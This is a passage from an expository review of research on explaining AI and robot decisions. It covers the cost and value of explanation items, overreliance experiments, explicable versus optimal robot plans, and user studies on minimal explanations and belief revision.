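Suppose, for illustration, that both took the milk, that Bob initially thinks the three possibilities equally likely, and that he always takes the action with the highest expected reward, tossing a coin if two are tied. If Alice names both culprits, he confronts both and gets a reward of 1. If she names only Charlie, Bob, if he takes her literally, thinks it equally likely that Charlie acted alone and that both were involved. Confronting Charlie and confronting both then have the same expected reward, 0.5, so he tosses the coin. He gets 1 if he confronts both and 0 if he confronts only Charlie, which averages 0.5. Naming Dana as well therefore raises the usefulness of the message from 0.5 to 1.

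With invented costs of 0.1 for naming one culprit and 0.3 for naming both, the shorter message is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the longer one 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so Alice names both. If naming both costs 0.8, perhaps because Dana is within earshot, the longer message is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and Alice names one. She switches to naming one when the second name adds more than 0.5 to the cost.

The value of the second name also depends on what Bob already believes. If everyone in the flat knows that Dana usually takes Bob's food and Charlie rarely does, Bob will assume from "Charlie took the milk" that Dana probably did too. He will confront both of them anyway, so Alice gains little by naming Dana.

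The value of a piece of information also depends on the decision the listener faces. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Bob knows about both but not whether either can cause fires, and he is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are equally informative, since each rules out one of the four causal stories he considers possible. But only the thatch bears on his decision, so adding the drought to the explanation would increase its cost without benefiting him.

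The rule for a single item can fail when a system builds its explanation one item at a time. The Fetch robot, for instance, can justify tucking its arm with two facts about crouching that are sufficient together but not separately. A program that stops as soon as the next item isn't worth including would never find this pair. The system has to compare whole explanations, which requires the large search that makes minimal explanations slow to compute.

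### What a listener infers from an omission

Information that a speaker leaves out can still influence the listener. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross with him. Bob knows his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before and wonders whether that matters. While Charlie is out of the room, Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross. She has time to give only one reason and says, "Because you were late."

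Taken literally, this adds nothing to what Bob knew. But if the birthday had mattered, Alice would have mentioned it, because that would have been more useful to him. He infers that it didn't matter and apologises only for being late. Harding and colleagues give him a reward of 1 for the right apology and −1 for the wrong one. Without an answer he would have to guess, and his average reward would be 0, so the explanation has a goodness of 1. Model reconciliation could not produce this explanation, because Bob's belief about his lateness needed no correction.

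The same kind of inference can make a short explanation harmful. A pragmatic Bob who hears only Charlie's name will suspect that Dana is innocent, since a cooperative Alice would tend to name Dana if she were guilty. Even when naming both costs 0.8 and Bob knows this, he thinks it twice as likely that Charlie acted alone as that both were involved, because Alice would always name Charlie if he acted alone but only half the time if both did it, since she could equally well name Dana. So he confronts Charlie alone and gets 0. The speaker rule gave the short message a usefulness of 0.5 because it assumes that Bob takes Alice's words literally. If Bob also draws conclusions from her silence about Dana, the second name is worth 1, and Alice should accept twice the cost to include it.

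The goodness of the short message is −1, because Bob would have confronted both roommates if Alice had told him nothing. For the same reason, naming both has a goodness of 0. Answering such questions can still help Bob. If Alice never answers, he always confronts both, which is right in only one of the three cases and earns him an average of 1/3. If she always names everyone responsible, and Bob can count on that, he earns 1 every time. A designer assessing whether explanations are worth giving should therefore consider all the cases in which the system would give them.

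How much a listener can infer from an omission depends on how much effort it would have taken to include the missing item. Harding and colleagues imagine a pigeon that pecks at a scarlet target. If someone says it pecked "because the target is scarlet", the listener may conclude that no other colour would do. But if the pigeon also pecks at blue targets, the speaker may have said "scarlet" just because "scarlet or blue" is awkward. A listener who allows for this will infer less from the omission.

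People have a fair idea of what is awkward for another person to say, but they know much less about what a robot leaves out and why. For example, a commander who hears only that the east corridor is clear may infer that the ceiling is sound, since a helpful colleague would have mentioned a dangerous one. But the robot may have left out the ceiling only because the route was already optimal in the corrected map without that detail.

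### Do people weigh the effort of checking?

The person on the receiving end has a similar choice to make, because reading and checking an explanation takes effort, while accepting the system's answer takes almost none. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a rational person who can either accept an AI system's answer or solve the problem alone. Let p be the probability that the system is right, q the probability that the person would be right alone, G the reward for a correct decision, K the penalty for a wrong one, and E the cost of the effort. Comparing the expected results shows that accepting is at least as good when

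p ≥ q − E / (G + K)

Suppose a person working alone is right 85% of the time, a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and the effort of working alone subtracts 0.2. The person is then better off accepting the answers of any system that is right more than 75% of the time, even if they would be right more often alone. If the stakes are ten times higher and the effort is the same, the threshold rises to 84%. An explanation can change the choice by adding a third option, checking the system's answer, which may take less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

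*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning in five studies with 731 participants. Participants had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people in pilot studies. In some conditions it also explained its suggestion by showing a route. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake. The main measure was *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted.

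The first study varied the size of the maze. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium mazes too. They explain the overall pattern by how much effort a highlighted route saves, which is little in a maze that people can easily solve by eye and a lot in one that they can't.

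They then made the explanation harder to use by writing the route out as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"). Participants accepted more wrong answers with the written route than with the highlighted one in both medium and large mazes. An exploratory comparison found the written route no better than no explanation. Both versions described the same steps, so they would be equal by a count of items, but the written one took more work to use because participants had to match words to squares.

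A smaller exploratory study changed the highlighting to make the AI's mistakes easier to spot. For 16 participants, the highlighting stopped at the wall that the AI had wrongly crossed. For 15 others, it continued beyond the wall in blue, and this group accepted none of the wrong answers. The route that stopped at the wall showed less than the full highlighted route. It led to less overreliance than the suggestion alone, but not clearly less than the full route. The groups were too small to conclude that blue highlighting eliminates overreliance.

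Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers in large mazes when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the last study, participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an added explanation for fewer credits. The study adjusted the lower amount after each choice until the two options seemed about equally good. Participants were willing to give up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

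These results are consistent with people weighing effort against reward, but they don't show that every participant was making a strategic choice. People may have rejected more wrong answers because a blue line running through a wall is easy to see. The bonus study is better evidence of a choice, since the mazes were no easier to check when the bonus was larger.

Mazes also suit explanations unusually well. A route through a maze is a complete justification that anyone can verify by looking, whereas a list of the words that most influenced a classifier is not. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say their findings may not carry over to high-stakes decisions or to questions with no clear right answer.

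Later research partly supports the idea. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people asked for AI advice less often, and gave more correct answers, when money depended on the result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) suggests that sources may work better than explanations because they make an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may just make it feel complete.

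Other findings are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports on an experiment in which showing part of a solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution, which took more effort to read, reduced it further. It also describes a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three interventions meant to make participants think for themselves failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions as evidence that explanations often don't help. It found no significant improvement in decisions from adding an explanation. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that checking the explanations in earlier experiments often took about as much effort as doing the task. A designer therefore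 can't assume that an explanation has any value for decisions until someone has measured it.

### Which decision, and on what scale?

To apply the marginal rule, a system has to know what the person is deciding. Guo and colleagues give the example of a physician who must choose whether to perform an invasive biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient is worth 0, and not performing one is worth ε, a value between 0 and 1. The physician should go ahead if the probability of disease is greater than ε. If ε is 0.5, the value Guo and colleagues use for demonstration, an explanation that raises the physician's estimate from 60% to 80% has no value, because the physician would have gone ahead anyway. If ε is 0.7, the same explanation changes the decision. The value of the information therefore depends on a judgement about how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared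 with a missed disease, which data about the patient can't settle.

They also prove that an explanation computed entirely from the input and the system's prediction is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has both. Any benefit must come from helping real people use information they already have. This applies to a physician who has the same X-ray as the classifier, but not to the commander, who hasn't seen the corridor that the robot has.

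The number of items worth showing can therefore depend on how well the recipient uses them. Guo and colleagues tested this on the auditing task of telling whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanation showed the one to five internal features that mattered most to the model's output. For an ideal reasoner, the features after the third added almost nothing. The language model that stood in for human auditors kept making better decisions up to the fifth feature, although even then the gain over having no explanation was only about 4 percentage points. Results from a language model are weak evidence of where people would stop benefiting.

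If the system doesn't know which decision the person faces, it can list the possible decisions and weight each by its probability. Where even that is impossible, Harding and colleagues propose a stand-in called the *manipulation game*. The listener picks one factor to change and scores according to how often changing it would change the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a drought 80% of the time and that 10% of roofs are thatched. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference 80% of the time, whenever there is a drought, while changing the weather makes a difference 10% of the time, so the speaker should mention the thatch. If either is enough to cause a fire, the figures become 20% for the roof and 90% for the weather, so the speaker should mention the drought. This matches experiments in which people cited the unusual cause when an outcome needed both causes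 and the usual one when either was enough.

The game is a reasonable guess about someone who wants to prevent the next fire, but a poor one about a commander who doesn't want to change the robot's route and only wants to know whether medics can follow it. Guo and colleagues suggest checking an explanation against a class of possible decisions, which is safer. But the system still has to choose if one explanation is better for sending medics and another is better for planning the next search.

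A robot that knew exactly what the commander was deciding and how the commander valued every outcome could skip the explanation and recommend an action. Harding and colleagues make a similar remark about people who ask "why?" with a specific choice in mind. Explanations are most useful when the person knows or values something that the system doesn't, or is accountable for the decision, but in those cases the system is least able to calculate what a piece of information is worth.

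Costs and benefits also have to be measured on the same scale. The credits in the maze experiment offer one, since they measure what people will give up for an easier explanation. But those participants were solving mazes for small bonuses, so we can't assume the same exchange rate for a commander's attention during a rescue. Economists who study limited attention don't agree on a single measure of cost either. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) lists several, including one based on how much a message reduces uncertainty and another in which each further unit of information costs the same. It also shows that AI advice can lead people to make worse decisions, leaving aside the effort it saves them, because it changes how much information they gather themselves. A commander who hears that the corridor is clear may stop watching the camera feed, and the value of the message should account for that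 loss.

A single total can also hide who benefits from a shorter explanation and who bears the risk. The company that runs the robot saves computing time and the commander saves attention, but the medics are at risk if the explanation leaves out the ceiling.

A system doesn't need exact figures if every plausible estimate of value and cost leads to the same choice. Alice only has to know whether naming Dana as well would improve Bob's decision enough to justify the cost, and the robot only has to know whether a warning about the ceiling is worth five seconds of the commander's time. If plausible estimates lead to different choices, the designer has to find out more about the person's decision or let the person ask for the information.

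## When is it better to act as people expect than to explain?

Deciding which items are worth communicating leaves the system's plan unchanged. A robot can also say less by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the person, though that plan is usually somewhat less efficient.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) demonstrates the choice with a Fetch robot in a damaged building. The robot has to photograph a spot, and its commander expects it to take a route that is now blocked by rubble. The robot's best route runs through a passage opened by the collapse. To justify that route, the robot has to make three corrections to the commander's map, two about the new passage and one about the blockage. If it instead takes a more laborious route and clears some rubble along the way, it only has to report the blockage.

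An *explicable plan* is optimal, or nearly so, in the person's uncorrected mental model, so formally it needs no explanation. It must also work in the robot's own model. The route the commander expects does not, so even the plan closest to the commander's expectations needs one correction. A *balanced plan* lies between the robot's optimal plan and an explicable one. The robot gives up some efficiency so that it has less to explain.

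*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) judges how sensible a plan looks by how readily people can associate the robot's actions with tasks, rather than by the plan's cost. A robot that drives away from its goal to recharge might do well on that measure, even if the detour looks wasteful.

### A price for each item

As before, R is the robot's model and H′ is the corrected mental model. Write |E| for the number of items in the explanation. The planner considers plans that work in R and are optimal in H′, and looks for the plan and explanation with the lowest value of

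|E| + α × [C(π, R) − Cmin(R)]

The part in square brackets is how much more the plan π costs than the robot's best plan. The designer sets the weight α, which converts that extra cost into items. A robot with α = 0.25, for example, will accept up to four units of extra cost to avoid explaining one more item.

Chakraborti and colleagues report average explanation lengths and plan costs from a user study of the rescue scenario. The last two columns below come from applying the formula to these averages, with 5.5 as the cost of the robot's best plan.

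| Plan | Items to explain | Plan cost | Total at α = 0.25 | Total at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 1.75 | 4 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 2.625 | 10.5 |

At α = 0.25 the robot chooses the balanced plan, which needs 1.5 fewer explanation items than the optimal plan but adds 3 units of plan cost, or 2 units per item saved. The explicable plan would save one more item but add another 7.5 units, which is more than the robot will accept. At α = 1 the robot accepts at most one extra unit per item saved, so it keeps its optimal plan and explains it. It chooses the optimal plan whenever α is above 0.5 and the explicable plan when α is below about 0.13.

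These thresholds only illustrate the rule. The three averages come from different numbers of cases (124 for optimal plans, 25 for balanced ones and 40 for explicable ones), and not every map had all three kinds of plan. A real planner would compare the plans available for a single problem.

At α = 0, extra plan cost doesn't count, and the results can be absurd. In one of Chakraborti and colleagues' tests, a Mars rover has received an update that lets it carry rock and soil samples together, but a Martian watching it knows only an older, very cautious version. Once in position, the rover can take a picture immediately. The Martian expects it first to collect a soil sample, report on it, empty its store, collect a rock sample and report on that. Justifying the direct plan can take six corrections to the Martian's beliefs about the rover, so a rover with α = 0 carries out all the expected steps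 instead.

With a high enough α, the robot always keeps to a plan that is optimal in its own model. If every detour adds at least one unit to the plan's cost, setting α to the total number of differences between the two models guarantees this, because no detour could then remove enough items from the explanation to outweigh its added cost. In the rover and robot barman problems, α = 1 was enough. The method can still shorten the explanation at this setting by choosing between equally good plans. For example, one route may need three corrections and another only one. The searches for minimally complete explanations can't make this choice because they start from a single plan.

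The program finds the best combination with much the same search as for minimally complete explanations, but for each corrected model it computes the optimal plans and their cost to the robot. It stops when one of these plans is also optimal for the robot, since longer explanations can't improve on that. The search doesn't depend on α, so a designer can change this weight later without repeating the search.

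Even an approximate version of the search, which examines only one optimal plan in each model, took between 53 and 5,576 seconds when the models differed in ten places. But the robot does this search while choosing its plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, a 2019 version of the paper, that the user then doesn't have to ask for an explanation and wait for the search to finish.

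### Do people ask about plans that already make sense?

In the second experiment of the 2018 rescue study by Chakraborti and colleagues, 27 people played the commander. Each participant saw 12 maps and knew that the robot's map might differ from theirs. The robot proposed a route on each map, and the participant judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. Participants who were unsure could ask for an explanation, given as changes to their map, or skip to the next map.

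On six of the maps, the robot proposed its own optimal plan. If the participant asked why, it gave a minimally complete explanation, a full model difference or a plan patch, chosen at random. On the other six, it could instead propose a balanced plan with a shorter explanation or an explicable plan with no explanation.

Participants earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one. They also lost 5 points each time they requested an explanation, but could skip a map without penalty. They were told they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan the robot couldn't carry out, although the experiment contained no such plans. Everyone received $10 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score.

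Participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly then made the correct judgement. This is weaker evidence for the minimally complete explanations and full differences, because the right answer after either was always "optimal", and anyone who trusted the robot would have given it. The plan patches are a better test because on four or five of the maps (the paper gives both figures), the patch showed that the plan would work but not that it was the best available, and participants could tell the difference. Most participants also agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

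Chakraborti and colleagues predicted that people would not ask for explanations of explicable plans, but participants asked for them about a third of the time. This was still much less often than for plans that looked suboptimal. The comparison in the 2019 balancing paper uses two maps, with 13 responses to explicable plans, so a third is about four requests.

Chakraborti and colleagues give two reasons for these requests. The game encouraged people to avoid risks, and people aren't perfect planners, so checking a route takes effort even when the map is right. They conclude that the formula, which currently counts costs from the robot's side, should also include people's effort in analysing plans and explanations.

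The scoring supports the first reason. A right judgement scored 70 points more than a wrong one, so an explanation that would settle the matter was worth 5 points to anyone who saw more than a 1-in-14 chance of being wrong. The threatened loss of 400 points made asking worthwhile even for someone who saw only a 1-in-80 chance that the plan was impossible. A participant who asked on all 12 maps and judged every plan correctly would still score 540, enough for the full bonus.

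Participants also knew that their map might be out of date, whereas the definition of an explicable plan assumes that people trust their own picture of the situation. A route that is optimal on an outdated map may not be optimal in the building, and here the explicable plans had almost three times the cost of the optimal ones on average. Someone who spent 5 points and received an empty explanation could easily have concluded that the two maps agreed.

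It is harder to explain why participants often didn't ask about a plan that looked suboptimal on their map. This happened around 40% of the time in the 2018 study and 20–25% of the time in the 2019 paper. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that people have a limited ability to work out whether a plan is optimal. They found no sign that requests fell during the game as trust grew. Some participants may also have seen that the route was longer than necessary on their map and marked it as suboptimal without wondering whether the map was wrong.

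Participants seemed to fall into two groups, one that asked for explanations readily and one that didn't. Chakraborti and colleagues take this as a reason to learn α for each person rather than fix one value for everybody. But two clusters can easily appear by chance among 27 people.

The sample is narrow in other ways too. Participants were 19 to 31 years old, and Chakraborti and colleagues had recruited for the first experiment by emailing students. None of the participants was directing a real rescue. The 2019 paper also reports 382 responses, although 27 people judging 12 maps each would give at most 324, and it does not explain the discrepancy.

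Participants in the study asked about balanced plans roughly as often as about the robot's optimal plans, as Chakraborti and colleagues expected, since both look suboptimal on the uncorrected map. A balanced plan therefore shortens the answer without preventing the question. This matters if an interruption carries a fixed penalty of its own. If any explanation adds a penalty equivalent to two items, on top of the items it contains, the totals in the table at α = 0.25 become 4.5 for the optimal plan and 3.75 for the balanced one. The explicable plan then has the lowest total, 2.625, provided that nobody asks about it.

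### When the same situation comes up again

The formula considers one plan at a time, but a commander who has learned that a corridor is clear may remember it on the next trip. With the same averages and α = 0.1, the explicable plan is best for a single trip, with a total of 1.05. Over three identical trips, its extra cost recurs each time and the total reaches 3.15, while the balanced plan totals 1.9 if one explanation serves for all three. Over ten trips, the optimal plan is best, with a total of 2.5, because it has no extra cost and the robot explains it only once.

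Acting as expected is therefore most useful for rare tasks, or as a temporary measure. Chakraborti and colleagues imagine a robot whose software update allows complex new manoeuvres that might alarm the person working beside it. The robot could reveal some of its new abilities and otherwise behave as before, so that the person learns about the changes gradually.

*Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) describes an experiment in which people decide, over four tasks, whether to monitor a robot. In each task, the robot can carry out a costly explicable plan or a less costly one that looks wrong to the person. The experiment compares a robot that takes the person's trust into account with robots that always choose the explicable plan, always choose the optimal plan or pick between the two at random. It measures team performance by adding the cost of the robot's plans to the cost of monitoring them. This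 measure would credit an explicable plan for letting the person stop monitoring, a benefit that the 2017 formula ignores.

Other later work focuses on the planning method. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) combines explicable plans and explanations in a single framework that ordinary planning techniques can handle, with less computation than a direct search through possible models. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with mental models*, develop "self-explaining plans" on the same principle. Their user study also uses a search and reconnaissance task, so it can't show whether people would respond the same way to, say, a delivery schedule.

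If explaining takes much less effort than carrying out the plan, a robot has little reason to give up efficiency. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a suitable method, in which the robot considers only plans optimal in its own model and chooses the one that takes the least effort to explain.

### Plans the robot should not adopt

The plan a person expects may be impossible for the robot. The formula excludes such plans because every candidate has to work in the robot's model, so the Fetch robot won't choose a route through rubble it can't remove, whatever the value of α.

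One reason an expected plan may be too costly, according to Chakraborti and colleagues, is a safety constraint that the person doesn't know about. But if the designer represents danger only as extra cost, the robot can trade it against the length of an explanation. Suppose that crossing a weak floor adds 20 units to the cost of a route. At α = 0.1 this adds only 2 to the total, which is less than the 2.5 items in an average explanation of an optimal plan, so the robot would cross the floor to avoid giving an explanation. The designer should make a sound floor a precondition of crossing, so that the planner rejects the route before it compares any costs.

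A safe and workable plan can still be unacceptable if it takes too long. If someone is trapped in the building, a detour that saves the commander a few seconds of reading makes that person wait longer. The commander may also need the correction for other decisions. If a robot takes the expected route through the loading bay, its route needs no explanation, but if it doesn't report the blocked corridor next to the bay, the commander may send the medics that way.

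## Why can a minimal explanation seem to say too little?

A commander who wants an explanation may still find that the smallest complete one, "The east corridor is clear", gives too little information. The most direct evidence from automated planning is an experiment in which people wrote the explanations themselves.

In the first experiment of a 2018 study by Chakraborti and colleagues, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans to a teammate whose map was wrong about where the rubble was. They explained the plans by correcting the map.

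Twelve participants only had to convince the teammate that each plan was correct and optimal. Another ten had to do this using as little information as they felt was necessary. Chakraborti and colleagues sorted the explanations by type and found that the first group mostly gave the full model difference, while the second mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

Chakraborti and colleagues expected both groups to leave out irrelevant details, but in the 2019 version of their paper they list this as a failed prediction and say participants "did not care to minimize". They suggest this was because the maps had few differences and nobody was short of time. Marking everything also saves the explainer the work of deciding which marks matter. The behaviour of the ten shows that people can find a very small explanation on a simple map when asked. It doesn't show that they prefer one, because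 the instruction nearly described a minimally complete explanation.

In their 2024 book, Sreedharan and colleagues note that most of these explanations matched one of the formal types, and conclude that people often calculate such explanations naturally. This conclusion seems too strong, because copying every difference from one map to another takes no calculation, and the researchers had shown participants how to annotate a map before they started. The 2019 paper acknowledges this priming.

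In the ratings that followed, more people in both groups agreed that map updates were necessary than that they were sufficient, and the ten who had to be brief were less confident. Many of the twelve had also written extra explanations in free text. Some participants compared the cost of the plan with the cost of its alternatives. (A summary table in the 2019 paper reports that participants "largely agreed" the corrections were necessary and sufficient, which is rosier than the account of the ratings in the same paper.)

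The doubts of the twelve are more informative because these people could mark every difference, and mostly did, but were still unsure that the marks were enough. Whatever they thought was missing was probably not another correction to the map.

The evidence is thin. All 22 participants were students, and the researchers excluded five more who misunderstood the instructions. The ratings come from people giving explanations, who may misjudge what a listener needs. But the free text and cost comparisons suggest some things that a set of corrections can leave out.

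### Working out what follows from a correction

A correction gives the person a fact but leaves them to draw the conclusion. A commander who has just learned that the east corridor is clear must still trace the new route, estimate its length, find the best alternative and compare the two before seeing that the robot's route is optimal. The formal definition assumes the commander can do all this.

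Suppose the robot adds that its route takes four minutes and the loading-bay route takes seven. This comparison doesn't correct anything on the map, so an algorithm that looks for the fewest corrections will never include it. But some participants chose to add comparisons of this kind.

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, attributes the need for explanation to differences between the system's model and the person's, and to limits on what the person can infer. Corrections address only the differences. The limits on inference may help explain why people in the second experiment sometimes asked about plans that were already optimal on their own maps.

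A more controlled test comes from outside planning. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, built a system that explains the conclusions of Consensus, a program that uses formal logic to detect events such as illegal fishing. Consensus produces a full chain of reasoning, and the explanation system can shorten it by leaving out three kinds of material:

- purely logical steps, such as repeating a fact that the user supplied;
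- the rules that connect facts to a conclusion, such as the definition of illegal fishing;
- background facts, such as the boundaries of a country's fishing waters.

Blom and colleagues recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111. Each participant saw six conclusions about the weather or activity at sea, each with a shorter and a longer explanation side by side. Participants rated both explanations on five statements. One statement was that the explanation gave sufficient detail, so the study measured perceived sufficiency directly.

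They generally rated the longer explanation higher. In 10 of the 18 comparisons, the difference was statistically significant on all five statements, although Blom and colleagues used a lenient threshold of 10%.

The connecting rules seem to account for much of this preference. The system leaves them out on the assumption that readers can work out the connection themselves. One participant found the explanation of a fog forecast without the rules "disjointed without explaining what the information is leading up to". Five people with a defence background took a version of the study limited to the maritime scenarios, and one pointed out that "illegal fishing activities", as legally defined, need not involve any fish, a rule that readers would be unlikely to guess.

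When participants compared the full chain with a version that lacked only the purely logical steps, about 65% said the full chain contained nothing more of use, and many found it repetitive. Adding background facts had mixed results. In one comparison, around 75% found nothing more of use in the longer version, which for a heatwave forecast included the fact that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25. But a participant who read about thunderstorm asthma, in which a storm sets off asthma attacks, was glad to learn the humidity because it showed how lightning and pollen could trigger the attacks.

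Participants therefore wanted the steps they couldn't easily supply themselves, and the number of steps was a poor guide to which ones those were. Two features of the design may have exaggerated their preference for detail. They saw the explanations side by side, which made omissions obvious, whereas someone who saw only the shorter one might not have noticed that anything was missing. The rules also appeared as footnotes, which readers could skip if they didn't need them.

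A list of corrections may also make it hard for people to work out what the corrections imply. Blom and colleagues cite Aronowitz and Lombrozo's argument that stories with a sequence of events and concrete details let people simulate a situation in their heads. A commander might find it easier to follow the robot's route from room to room than to take in the same facts as changes to a map.

### Leaving the foil unmentioned

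A complete explanation can rule out the foil without ever mentioning it.

Suppose the commander asks why the robot isn't using the loading bay, and the robot replies that the east corridor is clear. The robot doesn't mention the loading bay because the commander's map is already right about it. But the reply seems to answer a different question, and the commander may wonder whether the loading bay is blocked or whether the robot considered it. "The loading bay is open too, but that way is longer" would resolve both doubts, even though the commander already knew that the loading bay was open and could have measured the distance.

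Showing people the foil may not be enough either, because they can see that it differs from the system's choice and still not know why. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a system that lets users restrict a planning problem step by step and compare the resulting plans. Users generally found the comparisons useful for understanding how the planner worked. In one group, though, the median satisfaction rating was neutral, and some participants felt that the explanations were incomplete. One wanted to know how each change affected the plan, and another expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

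*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) compared several ways of explaining a robot's moves across a grid. Selective explanations, which left out some of the information, took people less time than the basic version but lowered their understanding. Contrastive explanations also took less time, and they raised understanding. This suggests that the lack of a comparison can bother people more than extra reading does.

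### Equally valid items can differ in importance

The basic search for a minimally complete explanation only counts items, so it cannot choose between two explanations of the same length. But users do distinguish between them. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* notes that users value formally equivalent corrections differently.

The evidence for this is a brief report, *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues, 2019). It examined how much importance people attach to being corrected about the current situation, the robot's goals, or what its actions require and do. People preferred explanations related to the effects of actions.

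The Fetch robot shows how a minimal explanation could seem thin to someone who cares about effects. Its minimally complete explanation states only a precondition, that moving requires a tucked arm. It leaves out the one item about an effect, that tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

People may prefer effects because effects show what is at stake. "Moving requires a tucked arm" sounds like a regulation, while "the robot may topple over if it moves with its arm out" describes what would go wrong. A designer can often write the same restriction either way. However, preferring one kind of item to another is weaker than judging that kind necessary. Zahedi and colleagues' finding could help a system choose between explanations of equal length, but it doesn't establish that people would find an explanation without effects insufficient.

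*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), a study of explanations for a car's decisions, also found that content matters. Every explanation used the same sentence pattern, in which the car took an action because of one or more reasons. Participants still preferred some types of reason to others on average, so the wording of the sentence can't easily account for the difference. The researchers found no significant link between participants' backgrounds and their preferences, so a system that knows only a person's age or occupation may have little basis for choosing which reason to give.

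### Finding out why the expectation was wrong

People often ask for an explanation because something has surprised them, and they may want to know how the system works as well as whether its decision was right. Riveiro and Thill (2022) gave people scenarios about an automated text classifier and asked what kind of explanation they would like. People preferred factual explanations when the classifier did what they expected and mechanistic ones, which describe how it works, when it didn't. The commander who sees the robot drive into what the map shows as a wall has also been surprised.

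People also seem to want more than a bare report of failure. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) showed participants a plan and an alternative that would fail, with two explanations of the failure. The first showed the situation in which the alternative failed and said that the next action was impossible there. The second named the missing condition. Nineteen of 20 participants chose the second. The few who said what else would have helped mostly wanted to know more about the rules of the task, such as which actions would have been possible at that point.

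People don't necessarily want a long list of cases, though. In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), participants read a conversation about delivering a package and chose between explanations of why someone's suggestion couldn't work. Of 39 participants, 94.8% chose a concise explanation over one that went through the failed plans one by one. A second test, with 60 participants, used landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. About 75% chose an explanation that named a landmark the suggestion made impossible, but 44% wanted an example of a failed plan as well, so for many people the general reason wasn't enough by itself.

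A surprise can make people doubt a general belief as well as a particular fact. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, gave 62 people sets of contradictory statements and asked them to explain what was going on. In one example, worried people find it difficult to concentrate, and Alice was worried, but she had no difficulty concentrating.

They could reject the particular claim and say that Alice wasn't worried. Or they could revise the general rule, for instance by suggesting that people who have ways of coping with worry can still concentrate. Vasileiou and Yeoh call the first kind of revision minimal and the second non-minimal, because the rule also supports conclusions about everyone else who is worried. For problems of this type, 132 of the 161 classifiable responses (82%) implied a non-minimal revision, as did 416 of 499 across all three types of problem in the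 experiment.

"Non-minimal" here describes the change in a person's beliefs, not the length of the message. "She has a way of coping" is about as short as "she wasn't worried", so the experiment doesn't show that people want longer explanations.

It is also debatable whether changing the rule is the larger revision. Vasileiou and Yeoh propose a measure that lists the particular facts a person accepts before and after the revision. It divides the number of facts that appear on only one list by the number that appear on at least one. Suppose Alice is the only person under consideration:

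- If the person drops the rule, "Alice was worried" stays on both lists. "Alice had difficulty concentrating" gives way to its opposite. Two of the three facts change, which gives 2/3.
- If the person keeps the rule, it follows that Alice can't have been worried. Both original beliefs give way to their opposites, so all four facts change, which gives 1.

By this measure, dropping the rule is the smaller change. It becomes the larger one only if the person knows of at least two other worried people, because dropping the rule then removes the conclusions about them too. The participants' choices may have been closer to minimal than the label suggests.

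In a second experiment, 60 people received explanations that participants in the first had written, and said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. Of the 313 responses that the researchers could classify, 289 were non-minimal, and people changed an average of 1.88 statements. But every explanation described something that stops a rule from applying, and the researchers told participants that the explanations came from a trustworthy source, so it was hard to keep the rule unchanged.

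The experiments still help explain why a short explanation can disappoint. "The east corridor is clear" corrects one fact on the commander's map. A commander who reacts as most of these participants did will also doubt that the map is generally reliable, and will want to know how much to doubt it. One more sentence, "The collapse opened several walls on this floor", would help the commander judge that. A minimally complete explanation would leave it out, because the route is already optimal once the commander knows about the corridor.

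### Do people prefer more causes or fewer?

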